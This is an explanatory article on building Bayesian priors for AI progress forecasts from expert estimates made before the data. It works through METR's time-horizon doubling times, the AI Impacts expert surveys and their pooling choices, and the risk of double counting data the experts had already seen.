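# Using pre-data expert estimates as priors for AI progress forecasts

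## What a prior is and when an estimate counts as pre-data

Forecasts of AI progress use measurements of what AI systems can do, such as their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) or the length of the tasks they can finish. They also use judgement about what the measurements leave open, such as whether a trend will last another five years. Bayesian statistics has a fixed procedure for combining the two. A forecaster first writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity made without using a given body of data, and then revises it using those data.

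The procedure goes wrong if the prior already reflects the data, which is hard to avoid in AI because most people who know the field well enough to give a useful estimate have also followed the results. A forecaster can instead use estimates experts made before the measurements existed, or derive a range from physical limits or a model of how AI develops.

### Bayes' rule

Let θ stand for the unknown quantity and y for the data. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, write Bayes' rule as

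p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(y)

Here p(θ) is the prior, and the likelihood, p(y | θ), is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of θ. The posterior, p(θ | y), is the distribution that a forecaster should hold after seeing the data. To calculate it, the forecaster multiplies the prior by the likelihood at each value of θ, then divides by p(y), which is the same for every θ and makes the probabilities sum to one.

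*Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) explains that the posterior depends mostly on the prior when data are scarce and mostly on the likelihood when they are plentiful. It gives the example of a company that wants to know how likely its new security system is to fail. The company has no record of failures, and a breach would supply only one observation. The posterior would then differ only slightly from the prior, so any decision would rest almost wholly on the experts' initial judgment.

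A prior so wide that it favours no value over any other is a poor way to avoid the problem. Mikkola and colleagues advise against practically flat priors because they cause trouble in the posterior. When data are few, a forecast made with a flat prior also reflects little more than the noise in those data.

### The time horizon

The best-known series of AI capability data comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed a metric called the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

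METR starts from self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the answer. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. The version of the task suite that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed has 228 tasks with typically about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead. METR then runs each AI system on the tasks several times and fits a curve for its probability of success, p, on a task of length t:

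ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). A stronger system has a higher α and therefore a longer horizon.

A system's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the system can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A system also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

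Plotting each system's horizon against its release date gives a growth rate, which forecasters usually express as a doubling time (about seven months in the original paper, for 2019 to 2025). The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) re-ran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is therefore a good example for showing the arithmetic of priors.

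### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a group of experts who have seen no time-horizon data estimate a doubling time of 10 months, with a 90% interval of 4 to 25 months, and the data alone give an estimate of 5 months.

A doubling time cannot be negative, and people are unsure of it by a factor rather than by a number of months. For example, 4 and 25 months are both a factor of 2.5 away from 10 months. It therefore makes sense to treat the natural logarithm of the doubling time as normally distributed. A 90% interval of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the mean, so the experts' interval of 4 to 25 months implies a log standard deviation (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm) of ln(25/4) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.557. Suppose the data have a log standard deviation of 0.20.

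When prior and likelihood are both normal, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average. The weights are precisions, where precision means one over the variance. With prior mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and data mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ (all on the log scale):

posterior precision = 1/σ₀² + 1/σ₁²

posterior mean = (μ₀/σ₀² + μ₁/σ₁²) / (1/σ₀² + 1/σ₁²)

The experts' precision is 1/0.557² = 3.2 and the data's is 1/0.20² = 25. They add up to 28.2, so the experts get 11% of the weight and the data 89%. The posterior mean of the logarithm is 0.114 × ln 10 + 0.886 × ln 5 = 1.689, which corresponds to 5.4 months. The posterior standard deviation of the logarithm is 1/√28.2 = 0.188.

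| | Doubling time (months) | 90% interval | Log standard deviation | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (prior) | 10 | 4 to 25 | 0.557 | 3.2 |
| Data alone | 5 | 3.6 to 6.9 | 0.20 | 25 |
| Posterior | 5.4 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 0.188 | 28.2 |

Comparing two candidate values with Bayes' rule gives the same result. On the log scale, the experts' distribution is about 2.2 times as high at 10 months as at 5. The data, however, are about 400 times as probable if the true value is 5 months as they are if it is 10. Combining these ratios favors 5 months over 10 by nearly 190 to 1.

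If the data were noisier, with a log standard deviation of 0.557 like the experts', the two sources would count equally and the posterior would be 7.1 months. The width of the posterior depends only on the widths of the two inputs, so it is just as narrow when the experts and the data contradict each other as when they agree. Here the disagreement is mild, since 5 months lies well inside the experts' interval.

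Small differences in the growth rate compound, so a prior that hardly affects next year's forecast can matter a good deal to a distant one. Shifting the doubling time from 5 to 5.4 months lowers the growth factor over one year from 5.3 to 4.7, and over five years from about 4,100 to 2,200. The posterior interval of 4.0 to 7.4 months corresponds to five-year growth ranging from more than 30,000-fold to less than 300-fold.

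All of this assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Whether it will is a separate question, and past data are only weak evidence about it. A METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper gives an example from the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding. One parameter sets how far future growth will outpace a steady exponential. There are few data on it, and changing it can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The answer to such a question depends almost entirely on the prior, however many models METR has measured.

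The data are also sparse at the top of the range, where forecasts begin. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January 2026 revision of the dataset, includes 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The later *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-written designs useful. Forecasts of when AI will do research on its own depend on how well it does this kind of work, and the long series on software tasks is only indirect evidence of that.

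### What "pre-data" means

Mikkola and colleagues describe priors as the information available "prior to considering the current data at hand". What counts as prior therefore depends on which data are being analyzed. The FDA, the US drug regulator, gives an example in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The main analysis of the phase 3 trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent *C. difficile* infection of the gut, formally incorporated results from an earlier phase 2 trial. Those results, which had been the data in the phase 2 trial, were prior information for the phase 3 analysis.

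The same goes for expert judgement. An estimate is pre-data with respect to a particular dataset if the expert did not draw on that dataset, or on the events it records, in making it. Put in terms of probability, someone who already knew the true value of θ would learn nothing more about the data from hearing the expert's estimate e:

p(y | θ, e) = p(y | θ)

This is the condition under which a forecaster may take the expert's distribution as the prior and multiply it by the ordinary likelihood. Nothing in it mentions time. A judgement from last week could satisfy it, if the expert had somehow missed the results. But outsiders can rarely check what an expert had in mind, so forecasters fall back on dates, and here three different dates are easy to confuse:

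- when the expert made the judgement;
- when someone published the dataset;
- when the events in the dataset became known.

METR's original dataset came out in March 2025 and covers models going back to 2019. An expert who answered a survey in mid-2024 cannot have seen it, but may well have spent a year using GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and may have read dozens of benchmark results for that model. Because the dataset covers models the expert could already have known about, the estimate is safely pre-data only for models released after the survey.

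A forecast can be published before a dataset and still not be pre-data for it. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that she extrapolated the trend measured through Claude Opus 4.5 and adjusted upward in case growth had sped up. The forecast is not pre-data for METR's Time Horizon 1.1, published fifteen days later, because that dataset re-measured models already in the old trend, including Opus 4.5 and two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. The forecast is pre-data for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

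Even that case is a matter of degree. The re-measurement lowered the horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, which Cotra could not have known in mid-January. But she did know roughly how capable GPT-4 was, and that is most of what matters for forecasting the trend.

A forecaster can often get around this difficulty by splitting the dataset. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's horizon estimates don't depend on release dates, which are used only to plot the horizons over time. A forecaster can therefore fit a trend only to models released after a survey, then combine the survey with that trend. The shorter series makes the likelihood wider, which gives the experts' estimates more weight.

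### Why forecasters want such priors

The main reason is independence. In the invented example, the posterior is a little narrower than the data alone would give, and that extra confidence is justified only if the experts didn't base their 10 months on the time-horizon series. Otherwise the forecaster is double counting the same evidence. Seeing a published figure can also bias an expert's estimate. One of the standard biases of expert judgement that Falconer and colleagues list is anchoring, in which people who start from a higher number give higher estimates, even when they mean to adjust away from it. An expert who answered before METR published a doubling time had no such figure to start from.

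An old survey is also a public record, so nobody can adjust it once the results are in. Drug regulators get the same protection by asking for the prior in advance. The FDA's draft guidance tells companies to pre-specify their priors and be open about how they built them, according to Healthcare Economist's *How does FDA recommend using Bayesian Statistics to inform Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2026). AI forecasting has no regulator to require this, but a dated publication gives much the same protection and lets people check the forecast afterwards. Cotra, for example, rechecked her January forecasts after seven weeks and found the software ones much too conservative.

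Using estimates recorded before the data existed is the easiest way to guard against hindsight. A forecaster writing a prior in late 2026 for AI progress since 2019 has to imagine not knowing what happened. Values near the actual outcome will seem more reasonable than distant ones, and the forecaster can't tell how much of that impression comes from knowing the outcome.

One objection to using pre-data estimates is that experts who had not seen the data knew less. Falconer and colleagues note that circumstances can change so much after a first elicitation that it makes more sense to ask experts again than to update the old answers, and AI has changed a great deal since the early surveys. The precision formula partly addresses this by giving little weight to experts who report wide uncertainty, but it doesn't correct for experts who knew little and still gave narrow intervals.

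## Turning expert surveys into a prior

Most of the dated expert estimates that a forecaster could use as a prior come from surveys of AI researchers. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 with nearly identical questions. Each respondent gives a few numbers, and an analyst has to turn thousands of these into one probability distribution before the survey can serve as a prior. Some of the analyst's choices hardly matter, but others move the median by decades or double the distribution's width.

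### The survey rounds

For the first round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning. The 2022 round drew on the same two conferences. For 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025) added four more venues, which brought the number of invitations to around 20,000.

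The table's last two columns give the year by which the pooled answers reach a 50% chance that machines can do everything human workers do, first with the question worded in terms of tasks, then occupations.

| Round | Dates | Respondents | Response rate | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
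| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 round is pre-data for METR's whole time-horizon series, but the 2023 round is pre-data only for models released after October 2023. A forecaster who reuses old answers also has to measure the expected wait from the date of the survey. AI Impacts pointed out in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the expected wait had shortened by about eight years, from 45 to 37, although the forecast year in the table moved only from 2061 to 2060.

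AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2023 round is still the best one for seeing how to turn survey answers into a prior, because its individual answers and analysis code are public.

The survey's response rate was 15%, so the people who answered could differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes several precautions. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents $50 and compared them with a large number of non-respondents. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected human-level AI sooner, so their under-representation probably makes the pooled dates a little late. In 2016, respondents from Asia put the 50% date for all tasks 30 years away, while North Americans put it 74 years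 away. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), raises the opposite concern, that surveys like this over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do. Both effects are probably much smaller than the effects of how the team framed the questions.

### Three numbers from each respondent

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for every milestone. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and said how many years it would take for the milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half received fixed years and said how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for occupations).

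The two formats produce different distributions, though they should agree because both elicit points on the same curve. In 2023 the pooled 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away among people who received fixed probabilities and 34 years away among those who received fixed years. The 2016 survey showed the same effect. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which format is more accurate, so they averaged over the two, a method also used in the later rounds.

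Combining the formats requires a full curve for each person, since one group never gave a probability for 2043 and the other never gave a year for 30%. In all three published analyses the team used the gamma distribution, a family of right-skewed curves for positive quantities. Its cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that the milestone arrives within t years, is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/s) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

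where k sets the shape, s stretches the curve in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability one. For a respondent who gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the computer looks for the k and s that minimise

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

In 2023, the median answers to the three fixed-probability questions about all tasks were 5, 20 and 50 years. For someone who gave those answers, a gamma curve with k = 1.5 and s = 16.9 years gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates, very close to the 10%, 50% and 90% in the questions.

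Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't in general pass through three points. The economy of the method was one target of Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, who reanalysed the 2023 answers. He found that when the gamma curve cannot match all three points it tends to match two and ignore the third. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. The squared error hardly registers this, since the two probabilities differ by only 0.1, but the odds differ by a factor of 777. Adamczewski prefers the log loss,

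−Σ [pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))]

which penalises errors near 0 and 1 much more heavily. Better still, in his view, are flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly.

None of this changed the pooled result much, because most of the gamma fits were acceptable and averaging mostly smoothed out the bad ones. A forecaster can therefore use the published curves for the middle of the distribution without worrying about the fitting.

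The tails are less reliable because respondents gave no dates for probabilities below 10% in the fixed-probability format, so the early part of each curve comes from the choice of family. For the respondent who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, the gamma curve implies a 1% chance within the first year. A lognormal curve (one in which the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed) fits the same three answers about as well but implies 0.04%. If capability data later point to a very early date, the factor of 25 between these priors will carry over to the posterior odds.

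### Averaging probabilities and averaging years

An analyst with a curve for each respondent can combine the curves either by averaging the respondents' probabilities for a chosen year or by averaging the years at which they reach a chosen probability.

Two invented experts illustrate the difference. Expert A thinks a milestone is 10% likely within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Expert B gives the same probabilities for 20, 40 and 80 years, four times as long. Each expert's answers fit a lognormal curve exactly, with a log standard deviation of ln 2 / 1.28 = 0.54.

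Averaging the years puts the 10% point at 12.5 years, the mean of 5 and 20, and the other two points at 25 and 50. Averaging the probabilities instead puts the median at 20 years, because A gives a 90% chance by then and B gives 10%. The pooled 10% point is 6.3 years out, where A gives about 20% and B gives almost zero.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50% |
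| Expert B | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years | 0.5% |
| Average of probabilities | 6.3 years | 20 years | 63 years | 25% |
| Average of years | 12.5 years | 25 years | 50 years | 4.5% |

The two methods give fairly similar medians but different spreads. With averaged years, the 90% date is four times as far off as the 10% date, the same ratio as for each expert alone. With averaged probabilities, it is ten times as far off. The ratios differ because averaging years drops the disagreement between the experts. On the log scale, each expert's own uncertainty contributes a variance of 0.54² = 0.29. The experts' medians are ln 4 = 1.39 apart, so each is 0.69 from the midpoint, and the disagreement contributes 0.69² = 0.48. Averaging probabilities keeps both, for a total variance of 0.77 and a log standard deviation of 0.88.

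The right method depends on why the experts disagree. If A and B agree on how AI will develop and each has misjudged the speed a little, their errors partly cancel and a compromise at 25 years makes sense. If A thinks current methods will suffice and B thinks they won't, one of them is probably close and the other far off. A compromise curve then gives most of its probability to dates that neither of them finds likely. AI experts often disagree in this second way, which is a good reason to average their probabilities when building a prior.

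Averaging years isn't even feasible with the real survey, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

Another candidate is the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme opinions more influence than the ordinary average does. Adamczewski compares a pair of forecasters who say 1% and 10% with a pair who say 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, which no amount of data can raise, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%. Analysts can cap the extreme answers first, but then the result depends heavily on the cap. For this survey, the ordinary average gives about the same result as capping answers at roughly 10% and 90%, which Adamczewski considers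 extreme because the survey asked for 10% and 90% dates.

That leaves the mean of the probabilities, which the survey team used, and the median. The median is convenient because it gives the same answer in both directions. In Adamczewski's comparisons, it always produced a narrower distribution than the mean, with lower probabilities for early dates and higher ones for late dates.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

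Adamczewski revised the published analysis by fitting flexible curves, taking the median across respondents, combining the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight, and showing how widely the individual curves vary. In his summary, the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. He recommends quoting those two dates and omitting the single median year.

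The table compares his result with the two earlier curves. The last column gives a rough log standard deviation of the waiting time from 2023, calculated from the 20% and 80% dates.

| Question and method | 20% | 50% | 80% | Log standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 1.4 |
| All occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 2.0 |
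| Both questions, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 0.7 |

(His rerun of the team's method for occupations gives 2110 where the paper has 2116.)

Two of the four changes account for nearly all of the movement. Merging the questions shifted the centre from 2047 to 2073. Taking the median mostly affected the width. Adamczewski reports that the choice of method makes little difference to the median year of either question. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and says he chose it for convenience.

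The width matters more in a prior than in a report of what experts think, because it affects how far later data can move the forecast. Halving the log standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.7 quadruples the experts' precision, and with it their weight against any later data. That extra weight comes mainly from a pooling method that leaves out the experts' disagreement, not from anything they knew. A forecaster who plans to update on capability data should prefer the mean, because too wide a prior does little harm once the data are good, while too narrow a one can keep the forecast wrong for years.

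### All tasks or all occupations

The largest effect in the survey comes from a seemingly minor difference in wording. "High-level machine intelligence" is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is achieved when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, the team told respondents to ignore jobs where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

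Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence), they can also do every occupation (full automation). Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents put it 69 years later in 2023, 104 years later in 2022 and 77 years later in 2016. Questions were assigned at random (in 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations), so the gap can't be due to different kinds of people answering. The gap also appears in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years away for tasks and 70 years away for occupations.

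Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They mention two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. If that is the explanation, it isn't obvious which answer is better. Thinking of a hard case could correct a careless first impression or give one vivid example too much weight.

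Answers to a third question in the survey point towards the earlier dates. The team asked respondents how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level performance since they joined it, then calculated how long the remaining distance would take at the same speed. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. However, each projection covers only one subfield, and machines could not do everything until the slowest subfield reached human level.

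People who cite a date from the survey usually choose the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found that seven gave a date for human-level AI, and six of those gave only the date for tasks. AI Impacts had done the same in its first summary of the 2022 round, though it admitted that leaving out the later dates biased the figure. The question's wording can also change when others report it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap but defines high-level machine intelligence as doing most professions about as well as a typical human. That definition comes from an older survey, and the 2016 team had deliberately replaced it with a more demanding one. Anyone who built a prior from the review would attach the 2047 date to a much easier milestone.

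A forecaster who builds a prior on one question alone therefore makes a strong assumption. The 10% date is 2027 on the question about tasks and 2037 on the one about occupations, so rapid progress in 2026 would be unremarkable under the first prior but surprising under the second. The simplest remedy is to include both sets of answers, as Adamczewski does, but average the probabilities. The medians of 24 and 93 years differ by a factor of 3.9. With equal weights, that difference contributes a log standard deviation of 0.68, before counting each respondent's uncertainty or any disagreement among those who saw the same question.

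The survey's question about tasks is a poor match for METR's measurements, even though both use the word "task". METR's tasks are mostly software problems, while the survey's milestone covers everything people do for pay.

### Disagreement and individual uncertainty

A pooled curve that reaches 50% in 2047 could come from thousands of researchers who are each very unsure or from two camps that are confident of opposite answers, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

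The raw answers allow a rough separation of individual uncertainty from disagreement between respondents. For all tasks, the median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years imply a log standard deviation of about 0.90 for a typical individual. Respondents' 50% dates range from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th, which implies a log standard deviation of about 0.95 between individuals, so disagreement and individual uncertainty are about equally large. For all occupations, the typical respondent was fairly confident, but respondents disagreed widely. The median answers were 40, 70 and 100 years, a log standard deviation of only 0.36, while the 50% dates ran from 20 to 200 years between the same percentiles, a log standard deviation of 1.1.

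This is only approximate, since the three median answers may not come from the same person, but the individual curves show the same pattern. Adamczewski found that for occupations, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%. In his combined result, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities of 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048, and 25% to 100% by 2103. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a post on the reanalysis, Grilo (2025) considered the quarter of respondents at 100% for 2103 overconfident. That seems right, since it is hard to see what evidence available in 2023 could have ruled out every obstacle for 80 years.

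The 95% confidence interval in the published graphs shows how much the average curve would vary from one sample of researchers to another, not how much the researchers disagree. It narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, even though opinions stayed as scattered as before. An interval wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

Treating survey respondents as independent measurements would make a prior far too narrow. If a forecaster did this for the 1,714 people who answered the question about tasks, each with a log standard deviation of 0.90, and added up their precisions as when combining experts with data, the combined log standard deviation would be 0.90/√1,714 = 0.022. Around a median of 20 years, the 90% interval would extend less than nine months to each side. But the respondents had read the same papers and attended the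 same conferences, so many of their errors are shared. Asking for probabilities instead of years changed the pooled answer by a factor of two, and a team using only one format could not have discovered this by surveying more people. Beyond the first few dozen, additional respondents mostly make the estimate of expert opinion more precise and add little information about when the milestone will arrive.

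### What formal elicitation adds

The survey takes about 15 minutes. Statisticians who need a prior for a serious decision usually spend much longer with far fewer people, in a procedure called formal elicitation. A facilitator agrees the exact definition of the quantity with the experts and lets them practise on questions with known answers. The experts then give a plausible range before a central value, so that they don't anchor on the central value. Finally, the facilitator shows them the probability distribution their answers imply and asks whether they accept it.

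AI Impacts did some of this when designing the survey. The team had test respondents think aloud while answering and rewrote questions they misunderstood. But none of the actual respondents saw the curve the analysts later fitted to their answers, and none had to reconcile a date for all tasks with a date for all occupations. In an interview, a facilitator could show the expert both dates and ask which one to change. The expert's answer would show whether the 69-year gap reflects a real belief about jobs or a mistake.

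Formal methods also specify how to pool experts' estimates. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts first write down their own distributions, discuss why they differ, and then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them. Roger Cooke's classical model avoids discussion and scores experts on test questions whose answers the analyst knows. It gives more weight to experts whose intervals are reasonably narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. The Sheffield discussion can uncover why two experts disagree, but a senior or forceful participant may sway the rest. Cooke's method reduces that risk but needs test questions that resemble the real one. For AI, the available test questions concern the next year or two, and skill at those may not carry over to a forecast for 2060.

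Formal elicitation also involves choosing what kind of quantity the expert will judge. Mikkola and colleagues distinguish asking about a model's parameters from asking about outcomes the expert could observe. The doubling time of a 50% time horizon is a parameter that few AI researchers have ever thought about, and none had in 2016. They can more easily say when an AI system will be able to complete a particular task.

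A model then converts the answer into a parameter. If the time horizon is now h and doubles every d months, it reaches H after

T = d × log₂(H/h)

months, so d = T / log₂(H/h). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horizon is 10 minutes, and the question is when an AI system will have an even chance of completing a job that takes a skilled person a month, or 167 working hours. That is 1,000 times as long, which is ten doublings. An expert who answers 4, 8 and 16 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% has implicitly given doubling times of 4.8, 9.6 and 19.2 months. The log standard deviation is 0.54, the same for the doubling time as for the date.

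The conversion can also be run backwards to check the prior. A doubling time of 4.8 months implies that the horizon will grow 32-fold in two years. If the expert finds that absurd, either the lower end of the prior is wrong or the expert doesn't believe in a constant doubling time. The second possibility matters more, because the formula would then turn a sensible date into a misleading rate. The starting horizon has to be measured, so some capability data enters the prior, but the effect is small. Starting from 5 minutes would add one doubling to the ten and lower the median doubling time from 9.6 to 8.7 months.

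By this standard, the best material in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI is its list of narrow milestones, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website from scratch. The 2023 survey had 39 of them, and around 250 people gave estimates for each. The milestones aren't fully observable, because one counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year of choosing to, even if nobody has built such a system. But they are far more concrete than "every task". A forecaster can't go back and run a formal elicitation with the researchers of 2016, but can still choose the questions those researchers were best placed to answer.

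## Did the experts already know the data?

The researchers surveyed in 2016 can't have used METR's time horizons, but they also knew nothing about large language models, so a forecaster in 2026 will often prefer experts surveyed more recently. Most of those experts have seen at least some of METR's measurements, and the forecaster has to find out how much the measurements influenced their answers.

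### Counting the same data twice

In the invented example, combining the experts' estimate of 10 months with the data-based estimate of 5 months using Bayes' rule gave 5.4 months, with a 90% interval of 4.0 to 7.4 months.

Suppose now that the experts had seen the data and had already made this calculation themselves, so that the result is their stated opinion. A forecaster who mistakes this for a prior and applies the data again gets

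posterior precision = 28.2 + 25 = 53.2

posterior mean of the logarithm = (28.2 × 1.689 + 25 × 1.609) / 53.2 = 1.651

which corresponds to 5.2 months, with a log standard deviation of 0.137 and a 90% interval of 4.2 to 6.5.

The error is easy to miss because the central estimate barely moves, but the interval narrows even though nobody has learned anything. The probability of a doubling time longer than 7 months falls from about 9% to under 2%. The error also grows with repetition. If a forecaster applied the same data to each year's expert opinion as if the experts hadn't already seen it, the estimate after ten applications would be 5.0 months, with an interval of only 4.5 to 5.6.

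The same calculation would be right if the experts had never seen the data and had estimated 5.4 months, with the same interval, from what they knew about computing costs and training methods. The experts and the data would then be two separate sources that agreed, which would justify the narrower interval. The experts' numbers are the same in both cases, so a forecaster has to find out how the experts arrived at them.

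### Seeing data and using them

Many experts fall somewhere in between. They have seen METR's graph but remember it vaguely, or they doubt that tidy software tasks say much about real work. A simple way to represent this is to raise the likelihood to a power w:

expert's stated view ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ)^w

An expert with w = 0 has not used the data, and one with w = 1 has used them fully. If the forecaster then applies the data at full strength, the data count 1 + w times. The table shows the results for the invented example. The first row always has the correct final answer.

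| The experts | w | Their stated view (months) | After the forecaster applies the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| had not seen the data | 0 | 10 (4 to 25) | 5.4 (4.0 to 7.4) |
| had seen them but gave them little weight | 0.2 | 6.6 (3.7 to 11.6) | 5.3 (4.0 to 7.1) |
| had used them fully | 1 | 5.4 (4.0 to 7.4) | 5.2 (4.2 to 6.5) |

When w = 0.2, the error is too small to matter, so a forecaster needs only a rough idea of how much the experts used the data, not proof that they knew none of it.

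An expert may also have deliberately given the data little weight. Someone who has studied METR's graph and still says 10 months probably thinks the graph is poor evidence about the question. A forecaster who gives the data full weight overrules that opinion. This may be right, but it means disagreeing with the expert about the likelihood, so it isn't a neutral update of the expert's prior.

A survey's date shows whether respondents knew a model's results only if the model was released after the survey closed. If the results came out earlier, respondents may have fully used them, discounted them or missed them. A survey that stays open for weeks can include all three kinds of respondents.

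### Before and after o3

An AI forecasting survey run by the website AI Digest was open when a major result came out. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question asked for the best score any AI system would achieve by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, but in late December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, that scored about 24%.

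Epoch AI's review of the results, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, puts the median forecast before the announcement around 30% below the eventual score of 40.7%, and the median afterwards about 10% above it. These must be percentage points, because o3's 24% had already beaten the earlier median, as Binksmith and colleagues point out. The two medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%.

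The median of all the answers was 40%, almost exactly right, but it was not typical of either group and would have been much lower with more early respondents. A forecaster who used this survey as a prior and then updated on o3 would count o3 twice for the respondents who already knew about it and once for the rest.

Most of the difference between the groups seems to come from the new starting point. Going from 2% to 11% multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about six, while going from 24% to 51% multiplies them by a little over three. So on this scale, the people who had seen o3 expected somewhat less progress, from a much higher base. For a forecaster interested in the rate of progress, the o3 result may therefore have influenced the late answers less than the jump in the medians suggests.

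The early and late respondents were different people, however, and nobody assigned them at random. Binksmith and colleagues promoted the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks. Well-known researchers also shared their forecasts while the survey was open, which may have brought in their followers. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts, so an influx of such people in January would have raised the median even without o3. This seems unlikely to explain a jump of 40 points, but it could easily explain a small one.

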